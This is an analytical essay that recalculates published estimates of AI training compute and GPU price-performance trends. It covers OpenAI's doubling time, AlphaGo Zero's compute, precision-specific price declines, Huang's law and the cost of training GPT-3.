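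The large change for Seq2Seq comes from an inconsistency in the post. The factors listed for its operation count multiply to 0.129 petaflop/s-days, about 50% more than the printed 0.085, so either the total or one of the factors is wrong. The error may be in the number of epochs, since 5 epochs instead of the listed 7.5 would give 0.086. The GPU-time calculation for VGG has a smaller error. OpenAI printed 0.12, but the factors give 0.101. Correcting this brings the results of the two methods closer together.

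The 33% figure works well as an average. The geometric mean of the five utilizations is 34% with the printed totals and 37% with the recalculated ones. It is much less reliable for a single run, since utilization differs by a factor of 2.7 between DeepSpeech2 and Neural Architecture Search. For DeepSpeech2, OpenAI assumed 50% instead, presumably because Amodei had helped to build the system and knew how it ran. Someone without that knowledge would have used 33% and got about half the counted operations.

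These percentages are also inferred rather than measured, so any mistake in the number of epochs, the length of the run or the operations per example affects the implied utilization, as Seq2Seq shows. They don't test the 17% figure for CPUs either. No calculation in the appendix uses that figure, so OpenAI's statement is the only support readers have for it.

### How far errors could move the doubling time

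OpenAI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the computation, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time. If GPUs really ran at 20% of peak rather than 33%, each estimate based on GPU time would be too high by a factor of 1.65. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying every point by the same factor shifts the line without changing its slope. If OpenAI had used GPU time for every system, it could therefore have used peak speeds and found the same growth rate, although every total would have been three times as high.

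The argument doesn't hold exactly, because the post mixes its two methods and a wrong utilization moves only the points that rely on GPU time. But the points that OpenAI marks as relying on GPU time alone include two from 2012 and 2013 and two from 2016, so the error would affect both the earlier and the later part of the line and would mostly cancel.

A drift in utilization is different. If engineers got steadily better at keeping GPUs busy and the estimates assumed 33% throughout, the later points would be too low relative to the earlier ones and the true growth would be faster than the fitted line. Falling utilization would have the opposite effect. A rise of 300,000-fold is 18.2 doublings, which at 3.4 months each take 62 months. A factor of 3 is 1.6 doublings, so an error of that size at one end of the period gives a doubling time of

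62 ÷ (18.2 + 1.6) ≈ 3.1 months or 62 ÷ (18.2 − 1.6) ≈ 3.7 months

Computation then grows by a factor of 14.6 or 9.5 a year instead of 11.5. If the estimates at both ends are off by a factor of 3, in opposite directions, the range of doubling times widens to between 2.9 and 4.1 months. Growth would match Moore's law only if the estimates were wrong by a factor of about 50,000. The post's main finding therefore doesn't depend on its assumption about utilization.

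### AlphaGo Zero and the TPU

The 300,000-fold rise ends with AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go in 2017. It is the most important point on the chart, and one of the points for which OpenAI published no calculation. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), an analysis of how long such growth could remain affordable, gives a figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days. Carey thanks Hernandez for discussions, so the number probably came from OpenAI. This is 320,000 times OpenAI's higher figure for AlexNet, which fits the post's "more than 300,000x".

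Almost all of AlphaGo Zero's computation went into games that it played against itself. *Zero performance*, a mailing-list discussion among Go programmers, compares the 64 GPUs that trained the network with an estimated 1,500 or more of Google's TPUs that played the games. An estimate of the total computation therefore depends mostly on the estimate for self-play.

DeepMind published enough detail for an operation count. In its longer training run, which lasted 40 days, the program played 29 million games and evaluated about 1,600 positions before each move. The network has nearly 80 layers, and each needs about 210 million multiply-adds for one position, so a forward pass takes about 33 billion FLOP. Self-play needs no backward pass. At an average of 211 moves per game,

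29 × 10^6 × 211 × 1,600 × 33 × 10^9 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

or about 3,700 petaflop/s-days, twice OpenAI's figure. OpenAI would have arrived at almost exactly 1,860 if it had counted each multiply-add as one operation, contrary to its own rule, or if it had used the network from DeepMind's shorter run, which had half as many layers.

Calculating from chip time is harder because DeepMind did not say how many TPUs played the games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) inferred the number from the speed of play. In the shorter run, the program played 4.9 million games in 72 hours, taking 0.4 seconds per move. This would have required 1,595 machines with four TPUs each, or 6,380 TPUs. For the longer run, the article assumed 0.8 seconds per move because the network was twice as deep. This gives 227,000 TPU-days, which would cost $35 million at Google's rental price of $6.50 per TPU-hour.

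The assumption of four TPUs per machine is doubtful. *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* starts from nearly the same figures but assigns one TPU to each game, which gives about 2,000 TPUs for the shorter run. It reports that Aja Huang, one of the program's developers, confirmed this number. The machine with four TPUs was the one the finished program used for its matches, so the $35 million estimate may be about four times too high.

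It also matters which TPU DeepMind used. The rental price is for the second generation, which Google advertised at 180 TFLOP/s. For the self-play of AlphaZero, a successor that followed within months, DeepMind used first-generation TPUs, which multiply 8-bit integers at a peak of 92 trillion operations per second. It probably did the same for AlphaGo Zero. Here are the results for the longer run at OpenAI's standard utilization of 33%:

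| TPUs per game | Peak assumed (trillion operations per second) | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180 | 13,500 |
| 4 | 92 | 6,900 |
| 1 | 180 | 3,400 |
| 1 | 92 | 1,700 |

The last row is the most plausible and comes within 10% of OpenAI's figure. That doesn't prove OpenAI calculated it this way, since halving the operation count gives an equally close result. There is also little reason to trust 33% utilization here, because OpenAI derived it from experience with GPUs.

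If AlphaGo Zero took 3,700 petaflop/s-days, the period contains one more doubling and the doubling time falls to 3.2 months. With the highest value in the table, it falls to 2.9 months. A precision convention that counted an 8-bit operation as a quarter of a 32-bit one, in proportion to the number of bits, would instead lengthen the doubling time to 3.8 months, because AlphaGo Zero's compute would be only about 75,000 times AlexNet's.

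Whether to count self-play as training makes a bigger difference than any of this. Adjusting the network's weights on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions each took about 7 petaflop/s-days. Counting only that, AlphaGo Zero used about 1,300 times as much compute as AlexNet, and the doubling time between them is 6 months. OpenAI had good reason to include the self-play games, because the network could not have learned without them. The comparison is still uneven, because AlexNet's total leaves out the work of the people who took and labelled its training photographs.

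The uncertainty about AlphaGo Zero matters much more for cost estimates than for the trend. Pricing OpenAI's 1,860 petaflop/s-days at the second-generation TPU's rental rate, with 33% utilization, would give $4.9 million. The estimate from TPU-days at the same rate was $35 million. The sevenfold difference comes from assigning four TPUs to each game and assuming each was twice as fast as the chip that DeepMind probably used.

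### The 33% on newer chips

OpenAI took its 33% utilization figure from GPUs for which the 32-bit peak was the obvious one to use. On a V100, 33% of peak is 5 TFLOP/s with the 32-bit peak and 41 TFLOP/s with the tensor-core peak. Anyone who uses the 41 TFLOP/s figure assumes that the program ran on the tensor cores and kept them as busy as programs kept the older GPUs.

Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, made that assumption to extend OpenAI's chart. He took peaks of 100 TFLOP/s for the V100 and 420 TFLOP/s for a board of Google's third-generation TPUs, and multiplied them by 33%. For the 2,500 V100-days of Image GPT, this gives 7.1 × 10^21 FLOP, though Lyzhov reported 6.5 × 10^21. Both figures are close to the estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 by Sevilla and colleagues, who also started from the tensor-core peak. Taking 33% of the 32-bit peak instead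 would give 1.1 × 10^21.

The choice of peak can therefore change an estimate about sevenfold, but assumptions about hardware and training time made a larger difference to estimates for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Lyzhov calculated that it took 2 × 10^23 FLOP, with 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs each. A commenter pointed out that he had mistaken chips for boards, which hold four chips, and corrected the figure to 6 × 10^22. An earlier calculation, based on DeepMind's announcement of an earlier version, had come to 2.4 × 10^24. It assumed that 600 agents had each trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs, while Lyzhov thought that the 14 days covered the training of all of them together. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40, of which utilization, at 50% in one calculation and 33% in another, accounts for a factor of 1.5.

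None of this changes Lyzhov's conclusion that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. He estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model and the largest run he knew of, used 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. A model on the trend line would have needed about 100 times as much as GPT-3. Even if he underestimated utilization by a factor of 3, the maximum possible, the newer models would still fall far short of the line. The shortfall would be even larger if they ran in 32 bits, or if AlphaGo Zero used twice as much computation as OpenAI thought.

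OpenAI's conventions are still in use, although the trend it reported has ended. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a large database of AI models, still counts a multiply-add as two operations and makes no adjustment for precision. For large training runs it assumes a utilization of 30–50%. It warns that estimates can be off by a factor of four when developers don't report which precision they used or whether they used tensor cores.

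### The trend with more models

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) applied OpenAI's two methods to a much larger set of 123 models and came close to OpenAI's result for the same years. For the 31 models from AlexNet to AlphaZero, it found a doubling time of 3.7 months (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 6.2). Extending the period to February 2022 raised the doubling time to 5.7 months.

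Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations. Growth may have slowed after 2017, or companies may have begun a separate series of very large models in late 2015, with budgets that broke from earlier trends. In that case, OpenAI fitted a single line to two different groups of models. Sevilla and colleagues favour the second explanation but admit that they first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match.

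The computation used by large models did not grow at a steady rate. It doubled every 3 months up to the end of 2017, based on seven models, and every 10.7 months over the longer period to 2022, based on 19. Two versions of AlphaGo are partly responsible for the difference. In this dataset, AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used 22 times as much computation as any earlier model, and AlphaGo Zero used twice as much again. These extreme values made the line in OpenAI's chart steeper because they came at the end of its period, but they made the large-model line to 2022 flatter because they came near its beginning.

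The new dataset also has a higher compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Until August 2021, AlphaGo Zero had the highest compute of any model in the set, ahead of GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so its total must be about twice OpenAI's figure or more. The operation count above agrees with that.

To allow for errors in utilization and peak speed, Sevilla and colleagues refitted the trend 1,000 times, each time multiplying every estimate by a random factor between one half and two. This correctly widens the confidence intervals, but it cannot reveal a drift in the errors over time, because random factors are as likely to raise an old estimate as a new one. Only a large drift would matter, though. If utilization had doubled or halved between 2012 and 2022 without the estimates reflecting it, the doubling time of 5.7 months would become 5.4 or 6.0 months, respectively.

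Later work has settled on a much lower growth rate than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts recent growth at a factor of 4 to 5 a year, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1 a year since 2010, a doubling time of about 6 months. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months is equivalent to a factor of 11.5 a year. In a five-year forecast, growth at 11.5 a year gives a total more than 170 times as large as growth at 4.1 a year.

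## AI Impacts' 2020 GPU price trends at three precisions

The cost of future AI models also depends on how fast computation gets cheaper. A March 2020 study by AI Impacts, written mainly by its researcher Asya Bergal, found that the price of a given peak speed fell tenfold in about 17 years for FP32, 10 years for FP16 and 5 years for "half-precision fused multiply-add FLOPS". At these rates, computation becomes about 4, 10 and 100 times cheaper over a decade.

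### The prices and the fitted lines

Bergal used two sets of prices. The first is release prices, which manufacturers suggest when a card comes out. The second is 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs from Passmark, a benchmarking website, apparently drawn from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. She trusted the Passmark prices more because people keep buying old cards as they get cheaper. After correcting for inflation, she split the Passmark prices into 10-day periods (30-day periods for 16-bit speeds, where data were sparse). In each period she discarded the cheapest 5%, which might be errors or tiny batches, and kept the lowest remaining price per FLOP/s. She then fitted an exponential curve to these minimums.

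| Speed measured | Years per tenfold fall, release prices | Years per tenfold fall, Passmark prices | 95% confidence interval (Passmark) | Fall per year (Passmark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 | 17 | 16.3–18.1 | 13% |
| FP16 | 8 | 10 | 8.8–11 | 21% |
| FP16 fused multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 | 4–5.2 | 40% |

The Passmark data run from March 2011 to January 2020 for FP32, but only from January 2015 for the 16-bit measures. In her summary, Bergal rounded the time for a tenfold fall in the price of computation from 4.5 years up to 5. At the unrounded rate, computation becomes about 170 times cheaper in a decade, rather than 100 times.

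The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Bergal calculated them by bootstrapping, which refits the curve to many random resamplings of the data. Standard bootstrapping treats the data points as independent, but one card can be the cheapest for months and account for many consecutive points.

For FP32, the two sets of prices differ by more than their start dates can explain. Using only release prices from 2011 on still gives 13.5 years, compared with 17 for Passmark prices. One reason is that the best card of early 2011, AMD's Radeon HD 5850, had launched at $259 but was already selling for $185. Passmark prices therefore started lower and had less room to fall.

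Cryptocurrency miners drove up GPU prices in 2017, so Bergal also fitted trends to the data up to the end of 2016. The time for FP32 prices to fall tenfold hardly changed, at 16 years. For FP16, she reports both a fall of 14% a year and a tenfold fall in 8 years. These figures are inconsistent, because at 14% a year a tenfold fall takes about 15 years. If the 14% is correct, FP16 prices were falling at about the same rate as FP32 prices before the mining boom, though two years of FP16 data are too few to be sure.

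### What sets the third series apart

Only one of the three series is labeled "fused multiply-add", but the ordinary peaks used in the other two are also based on multiply-adds. In a footnote, the study calculates the peak of an older NVIDIA card, the K40, this way.

The third series includes tensor cores, which perform only multiply-adds. Bergal took all her FP16 data and added the tensor-core peaks of the GPUs that have them. The two series are therefore identical before tensor cores, and the whole difference between 10 years and 4.5 years comes from a few cards near the end of the period.

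### A one-time gain fitted as a yearly rate

Bergal suspected that the price of FP16 performance had fallen faster than that of FP32 because FP16 was "catching up", as manufacturers devoted more of each chip to 16-bit arithmetic. That shift can continue only until the whole chip is used for it. But fitting an exponential curve to the prices converts the resulting decline into an annual percentage, which a forecaster may then extend for decades.

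The sizes of the differences fit her explanation. Over the five years of 16-bit data, the fitted rates imply that prices fell by a factor of 2.0 for FP32, 3.2 for FP16 and 12.9 with tensor cores. Relative to FP32, prices fell by a further factor of 1.6 for FP16 and 6.6 with tensor cores. On a V100, switching from FP32 to FP16 doubles peak FLOP/s, and switching from FP32 to tensor cores multiplies it by eight. Both relative price declines are smaller than the one-time gain from the corresponding switch, so the switch could account for them without a lasting difference in rates.

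The timing fits too. Suppose that a price falls steadily and then drops once by a factor S, after a fraction f of an observation period of T years. With evenly spaced data, a straight line through the logarithms is steeper than the steady trend by

6 × f × (1 − f) × log₁₀(S) ÷ T

powers of ten per year. Bergal estimated that certain tensor-core GPUs improved on existing hardware by about half a power of ten, so log₁₀(S) is 0.5. NVIDIA began selling gaming cards with tensor cores in September 2018, about 74% of the way through the five years. The formula gives 0.115. Adding this to the FP16 rate of 0.1, which is a tenfold fall in 10 years, gives 0.215, or a tenfold fall in 4.6 years. Bergal found 4.5. A single drop in price is enough to explain the fast trend.

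Release prices also suggest that something other than general progress affected the trends. The lowest price for FP32 performance had not fallen since 2017, when it was $0.03 per GFLOPS. Bergal offered a $20 bounty on Facebook for anything cheaper, and nobody claimed it. She pointed out that prices had also stalled between 2009 and 2011, so the pause alone proves little. But FP32 may have become a lower priority for manufacturers, as double precision had before it. In 2017 AI Impacts had found no improvement in double-precision price-performance for five years, and guessed that manufacturers were sacrificing it for single precision.

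All three trends also use peak speeds, and utilization may have changed with the hardware. A program that keeps FP32 cores 60% busy might keep the faster tensor cores only 30% busy. If utilization halved in this way, the price of achieved speed would have fallen by a factor of 6.5 in five years instead of 12.9, and a tenfold fall would take 6.2 years.

### The 2018 dispute over the slow trend

Two readers had argued about this in the comments on *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), an essay that doubted whether human-level AI would arrive soon. One claimed that chips for neural networks were improving by a factor of 4 to 10 each year. The other replied with AI Impacts' 2017 estimate that single-precision price-performance improved tenfold only every 10 to 16 years.

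The optimist objected that this estimate counted the wrong operations. NVIDIA's top cards had gone from about 400 GFLOPS in 2008 to 110,592 GFLOPS in tensor operations in 2018, a rise that the optimist put at something like a thousandfold. In fact it is 276-fold. The critic then pointed out that the 2008 card, the GTX 280, reached 620 GFLOPS, and that prices had risen as well. The GTX 280 had cost $650 and the Titan V, the 2017 card with the tensor cores, cost $3,000. Per dollar, the improvement over nine years was

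(110,000 ÷ 620) × (650 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 38

The critic called this slower than Moore's law. That is true if Moore's law means a doubling every 18 months, or a factor of 64 in nine years. If it means the more usual doubling every two years, the factor is 23, and the GPUs improved faster than that.

Neither of them separated the tensor cores from the rest. The Titan V uses the same chip design as the V100, so at a given clock speed its tensor peak is eight times its FP32 peak. Dividing 38 by eight leaves a factor of 4.8 for FP32, a rate of tenfold in 13 years. That is in the middle of the range the optimist disputed.

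The optimist was right that the slow trend left out a large and useful gain, but had no good evidence for growth of 4 to 10 times a year. One example was NVIDIA's DGX-2 computer of 2018, which cost $400,000 and supposedly trained networks ten times as fast as the $149,000 DGX-1 of the year before. The critic answered that it had only twice the FLOPS. A dollar therefore bought a quarter less peak speed than a year earlier, but nearly four times as much of the claimed training speed. The critic attributed the tenfold speed-up to a jump in specialised hardware that nobody could extrapolate. Bergal later gave a similar explanation for the faster fall in 16-bit prices. But the critic had also expected tensor speeds to grow in proportion to ordinary FLOPS, and they had just grown eight times as much. By the end the optimist had moved closer to the critic's view, dating the acceleration to about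 2016 and attributing it to specialised chips.

### Why the choice hardly affected Carey's forecast

Carey used the slow trend in his 2018 analysis of OpenAI's "AI and Compute". He assumed that the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The 4-year figure came from AI Impacts' long-run trend, and the 12-year figure came from its recent GPU data, which reflected single-precision and graphics performance rather than tensor cores.

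If computation grows tenfold every a years and its price falls tenfold every b years, the cost of the largest training run grows tenfold every

1 ÷ (1/a − 1/b) years

With OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months, a is 0.969 years. Carey mistakenly subtracted 1/b from 0.969 instead of from 1/0.969, which is 1.032. His published range of 1.1 to 1.4 years should have been 1.05 to 1.28.

The table shows the corrected results for his two price trends and Bergal's three. The last column gives how long the cost takes to rise from $10 million (his estimate for AlphaGo Zero) to $200 billion (1% of American GDP).

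| Years per tenfold fall in price | Years per tenfold rise in cost | Years from $10 million to $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (Bergal, FP32) | 1.03 | 4.4 |
| 12 (Carey, slow) | 1.05 | 4.5 |
| 10 (Bergal, FP16) | 1.07 | 4.6 |
| 5 (Bergal, tensor cores) | 1.20 | 5.2 |
| 4 (Carey, fast) | 1.28 | 5.5 |

Carey's conclusion that government money would run out in 5 to 6 years holds whichever precision is used. Switching from the slowest of Bergal's price trends to the fastest postpones that point by nine months, because computation was growing so fast that even a tenfold fall in price every five years offset only a fifth of the growth.

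The choice of precision matters more when computation grows slowly. If computation grows 4.1 times a year, the rate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the same rise in cost takes 7.8 years with the FP32 trend and 10.4 with the tensor-core trend. If the budget doesn't grow, computation grows only as prices fall, and a tenfold increase takes 17 years with the FP32 trend and 5 with the tensor-core trend.

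Carey also considered new hardware that would make computation 1,000 times cheaper on top of the usual trend, and treated it as a single gain that would add 3 to 4 years. Tensor cores can be treated the same way. With the 17-year trend and one eightfold gain, the money lasts 5.3 years, almost the same as with the 5-year trend. The two methods diverge over a longer period because using the 5-year trend means assuming that similar gains will continue.

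### What larger datasets found

In 2022 Epoch AI analysed 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FP32 FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew tenfold in 8.2 years. That is much faster than Bergal's estimate of 17 years for a tenfold increase, or 12.5 years using release prices. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI fitted a line to all GPUs, while Bergal followed only the cheapest per FLOP/s. When Epoch AI used only the best GPU of each month, the tenfold time rose to 9.8 years.

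For the 91 GPUs with 16-bit data, the doubling time was 2.30 years. The interval was wide, from 1.69 to 3.62 years, so Epoch AI found no significant difference between the two precisions. It attributed Bergal's much faster third trend to her use of only nine data points. That criticism is fair, but tensor cores are probably the larger reason, because Epoch AI's 16-bit speeds appear to exclude them. One Epoch AI author later acknowledged that FP32 was the wrong thing to measure for modern machine learning.

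Epoch AI quotes Bergal's results as 14.7, 10.0 and 6.1 years, which match neither column of her table. The likely explanation is a confusion between falling prices and rising performance. By release price, she found that costs fell by 17%, 26% and 46% a year. Someone who reads these as yearly *gains* in speed per dollar gets

log(10) ÷ log(1.17) ≈ 14.7 years

and, with 1.26 and 1.46, exactly the other two figures. But if a price falls by 17%, the same money buys 1 ÷ 0.83 = 1.205 times as much, a gain of 20.5%, which gives about 12.4 years. The mistake grows with the rate. A price fall of 46% is a gain of 85%, so the third trend becomes 3.7 years instead of 6.1.

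Using later data, Epoch AI separated steady growth from the gains of new formats. Its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compared each chip's peak speeds in lower-precision formats with its FP32 peak. On average, tensor cores were about 5 times as fast with TF32, 8 times with FP16 and 13 times with 8-bit integers. Epoch AI equated these gains with 3 to 9 years of ordinary progress, though at its own doubling time of 2.3 years, even the fivefold gain equals more than 5 years. Its update, which includes chips up to August 2025, gives averages of 6, 11 and 13. The update also lists the H100, NVIDIA's 2022 data-centre chip, as 59 times as fast with 8-bit integers as with FP32. The 2023 article gave 30, so the new figure probably uses the doubled peak for sparse computations.

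Growth looks steadier within a single format. Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit speed of machine-learning chips, measured per chip rather than per dollar, has grown by 36% a year, with a similar trend in 32 bits. It counts the improvements from tensor cores and special formats separately. If Bergal's explanation is right, we should expect speeds to differ between formats but grow at similar rates. The rate is uncertain, though, because Epoch AI gave it as around 20% a year when it introduced its hardware database.

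### The 2026 study of data-centre GPUs

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found faster rates by combining peaks with and without tensor cores, which Epoch AI separates. For 102 GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, they used the tensor-core peak wherever a GPU had one. 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year and 32-bit speed per dollar by 31.3%, which is tenfold in 6.7 and 8.5 years respectively. Counting the doubled peaks for sparse computations raises the rates to 49.7% and 39.6%.

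Both series change what they measure partway through. Chips from before 2016 had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, so the 16-bit series uses their FP32 speed instead. From 2020, the 32-bit series uses TF32 speed on tensor cores, although TF32 numbers have only 19 bits. The prices are also uncertain because NVIDIA doesn't publish official ones for its top chips, and the comparison excludes a third of the GPUs for lack of a price.

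Del Sozzo and colleagues defend the combination on the grounds that tensor cores and general-purpose cores compete for the same space on the chip. They are right if the question is how much more 16-bit arithmetic a dollar buys than in 2007, but for a forecast it helps to remove the tensor cores' contribution. Growth of 40.8% a year compounds to a gain of about 470-fold over 18 years. The H100's tensor cores do 16-bit arithmetic about 15 times as fast as its other cores do FP32, and on the B300 of 2025 the ratio is about 28. Dividing the 470-fold gain by these ratios leaves growth of roughly 17 to 21% a year, or tenfold in 12 to 15 years, which is close to what AI Impacts had found for FP32.

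The gain also may not have been a one-time one, because the ratio of tensor cores' 16-bit speed to FP32 speed kept rising after the V100, where it was 8 in 2017. NVIDIA gave tensor cores a growing share of the chip, and over eight years their 16-bit speed grew about 17% a year faster than FP32. A forecaster who relied on Bergal's FP32 trend in 2020 would have missed this, while her 5-year trend would have overestimated how fast 16-bit arithmetic became cheaper. Adding 17% a year to the FP32 trend gives a tenfold fall in the price of 16-bit arithmetic in about 8 years. This figure is rough because it combines the prices of mostly consumer cards with the speeds of data-centre chips.

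| Study | Prices | FP32 (years per tenfold gain) | FP16 without tensor cores | 16-bit with tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Release | 12.5 | 8 | 4 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Passmark | 17 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2022, all GPUs | Release | 8.2 | 7.6 | – |
| Epoch AI, 2022, best of each month | Release | 9.8 | – | – |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Release | 8.5 (TF32 from 2020) | – | 6.7 |

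### Huang's law

The fastest trend in circulation is "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The original version was a 25-fold gain in GPU speed every five years, or a doubling about every 13 months. In 2024 NVIDIA presented a stronger version, a thousandfold gain in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that this comparison runs from the P100 of 2016, at 19 TFLOP/s in FP16, to the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity. That is growth of 138% a year, but the two speeds are for different kinds of arithmetic.

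Most of the gain disappears when the conventions are held constant. The table shows the effect of removing one change at a time, using the V100's fourfold increase from general-purpose FP16 to tensor cores.

| Change removed | Factor | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,050 |
| Operations skipped through sparsity | 2 | 526 |
| FP4 instead of FP16 | 4 | 132 |
| Tensor cores instead of general-purpose cores | 4 | 33 |

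Part of the 33-fold gain over eight years came with more expensive GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release price of each year's top GPU rose by 22.7% a year, or about fivefold in eight years. The gain per dollar was therefore about 6.4-fold over eight years, equivalent to tenfold in ten years.

The conventions that inflate Huang's law can't keep changing at this pace, because an FP4 number has four bits and its length can be halved only twice more, to a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that even their own, much lower growth rates will continue, because shorter number formats and chips made of several pieces may soon bring diminishing returns.

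## What it cost to train GPT-3, 2020

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. Its paper on the model gives the amount of computation but not the cost. The most often quoted figure, $4.6 million, comes from a blog post that Lambda, a GPU rental company, published on 3 June 2020.

The operation count is OpenAI's own. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each weight takes 6 FLOP per token, 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass:

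174.6 × 10^9 weights × 300 × 10^9 tokens × 6 ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

Training GPT-3 took an estimated 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, about twice OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero. The GPT-3 estimate leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, because it typically accounts for less than 10% of the total compute in models like this.

Chuan Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Lambda's blog post, assumed that a V100 runs at 28 TFLOP/s and costs $1.50 an hour:

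3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (28 × 10^12) ≈ 1.12 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 355 years

355 years × 8,760 hours × $1.50 ≈ $4.66 million

Li reduced this figure to $4.6 million. Running 10,000 GPUs for 13 days costs the same as running one for 355 years, provided that each still runs at 28 TFLOP/s.

### The same run at other speeds

The table varies only the speed and keeps Li's operation count and price. It includes the 24.6 TFLOP/s that OpenAI measured when running GPT-3 on its V100s and reported to outside researchers in early 2021.

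| Speed assumed | TFLOP/s | GPU-years | Cost at $1.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of FP32 peak | 5.2 | 1,900 | $25 million |
| FP32 peak | 15.7 | 634 | $8.3 million |
| Measured by OpenAI | 24.6 | 405 | $5.3 million |
| Li's assumption | 28 | 355 | $4.7 million |
| One third of tensor-core peak | 41.7 | 239 | $3.1 million |
| Tensor-core peak | 125 | 80 | $1.0 million |

The measured speed is higher than the FP32 peak, so OpenAI must have done most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. That rules out the top two rows. Of the remaining estimates, Li's is the closest to the cost at the measured speed, at about 12% below it. Assuming one third of the tensor-core peak gives a cost that is 41% too low, even though that assumption looks more careful.

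Li described 28 TFLOP/s as a theoretical speed and wrote that training would cost "over $4.6M", as if the figure were a minimum. At the V100's actual theoretical maximum for this kind of arithmetic, the minimum cost is $1.0 million.

### Two omissions that nearly cancelled

Li got 28 TFLOP/s by doubling the FP32 peak of the expansion-slot V100, which is 14 TFLOP/s. The result is the 16-bit peak of the general-purpose cores and only 22% of the server version's tensor-core peak of 125 TFLOP/s, so ignoring the tensor cores made the assumed speed 4.5 times too low. Li also did not reduce the peak to account for utilization. OpenAI's measured speed is about 20% of the tensor-core peak, so this omission made the assumed speed 5.1 times too high. Together, the two omissions made it 14% too high.

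In a footnote, which the post carried by January 2023 at the latest, Li gives the tensor cores' peak as 112 TFLOP/s and explains why he didn't use it. Mixed precision, he writes, usually makes image models a little less than twice as fast as FP32 does, and language models up to four times as fast, far short of the eightfold difference between the peaks. This is an argument about utilization, although Li doesn't call it that. Such speed-ups are relative to real FP32 programs, which run below the FP32 peak of 14 TFLOP/s. If an FP32 program reaches 60% of that peak, or 8.4 TFLOP/s, a speed-up of two to four times gives 17 to 34 TFLOP/s, and OpenAI's measured speed is near the middle of that range. Li's 28 TFLOP/s was a reasonable guess at an achieved speed, but he labelled it theoretical.

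The same method fails on newer chips. BLOOM is an open language model of about GPT-3's size that its developers trained on A100s. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training ran at 150 TFLOP/s per chip, 48% of the tensor-core peak. The A100's FP32 peak is 19.5 TFLOP/s, so doubling it gives 39 TFLOP/s and a cost estimate nearly four times too high.

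### Renting and owning

Once the speed is known, the price per GPU-hour is the larger uncertainty. At 24.6 TFLOP/s, GPT-3 took 3.55 million V100-hours. At the $3.06 an hour that Cloudmaven lists for a V100, the run would cost $10.9 million, about twice as much as at Li's price of $1.50. Li describes his price both as the lowest he could find for a three-year reservation and as Lambda's own. Lambda had an interest in showing how cheap its GPUs were, but a low price is also closer to what a large customer would pay.

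Instead of using a rental price, an estimate can amortize the hardware's purchase price, charging the training run for the share of the hardware's useful life that it uses. Neither method is obviously right for GPT-3, because OpenAI trained it on a cluster that its partner Microsoft provided. OpenAI's cost depended on the terms between the two companies, while Microsoft's was closer to an owner's cost.

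Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates the cost to someone who owns the hardware. For GPUs whose model was known, it used the highest available floating-point peak, which for the V100 is the tensor-core peak, and assumed 35% utilization. It priced a V100 at $9,030 and assumed two years of continuous use before replacement, which works out to $0.52 an hour. The resulting estimate for GPT-3 was $1.1 million, about a quarter of Li's. The lower hourly price accounts for a factor of 2.9 and the higher speed for a factor of 1.4.

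Epoch AI assumed 35% utilization for all 124 AI systems in its study, although an appendix cites 20% for GPT-3. It made this simplifying assumption because information about the utilization of individual systems is often unreliable. At the measured speed, the study's hourly price gives a training cost of $1.8 million for GPT-3.

The mismatch also affects Epoch AI's estimate of energy cost as a share of hardware cost. Training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours, which cost about $167,000 at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, and Epoch AI put the share at 15%. The energy figure reflects the hours the GPUs actually ran, while the hardware cost reflects the smaller number of hours implied by 35% utilization. Using the actual hours for both reduces the share to 9%.

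Epoch AI also estimated costs without looking up the hardware, by taking computation per dollar from its price trend for all GPUs. This gave $0.7 million for GPT-3, which looks like a mild underestimate but contains two more large errors in opposite directions. The trend measures FP32 speed, which is an eighth of the V100's tensor-core speed, so this alone should make the estimate about eight times too high. But the trend also includes many gaming cards, which are much cheaper for their speed than data-centre GPUs. The $0.7 million estimate implies that the trend put one GFLOPS at about $0.05 in 2020, while a V100 at Epoch AI's price cost $0.64 per GFLOPS in FP32. This thirteenfold difference in price slightly outweighs the eightfold difference in speed.

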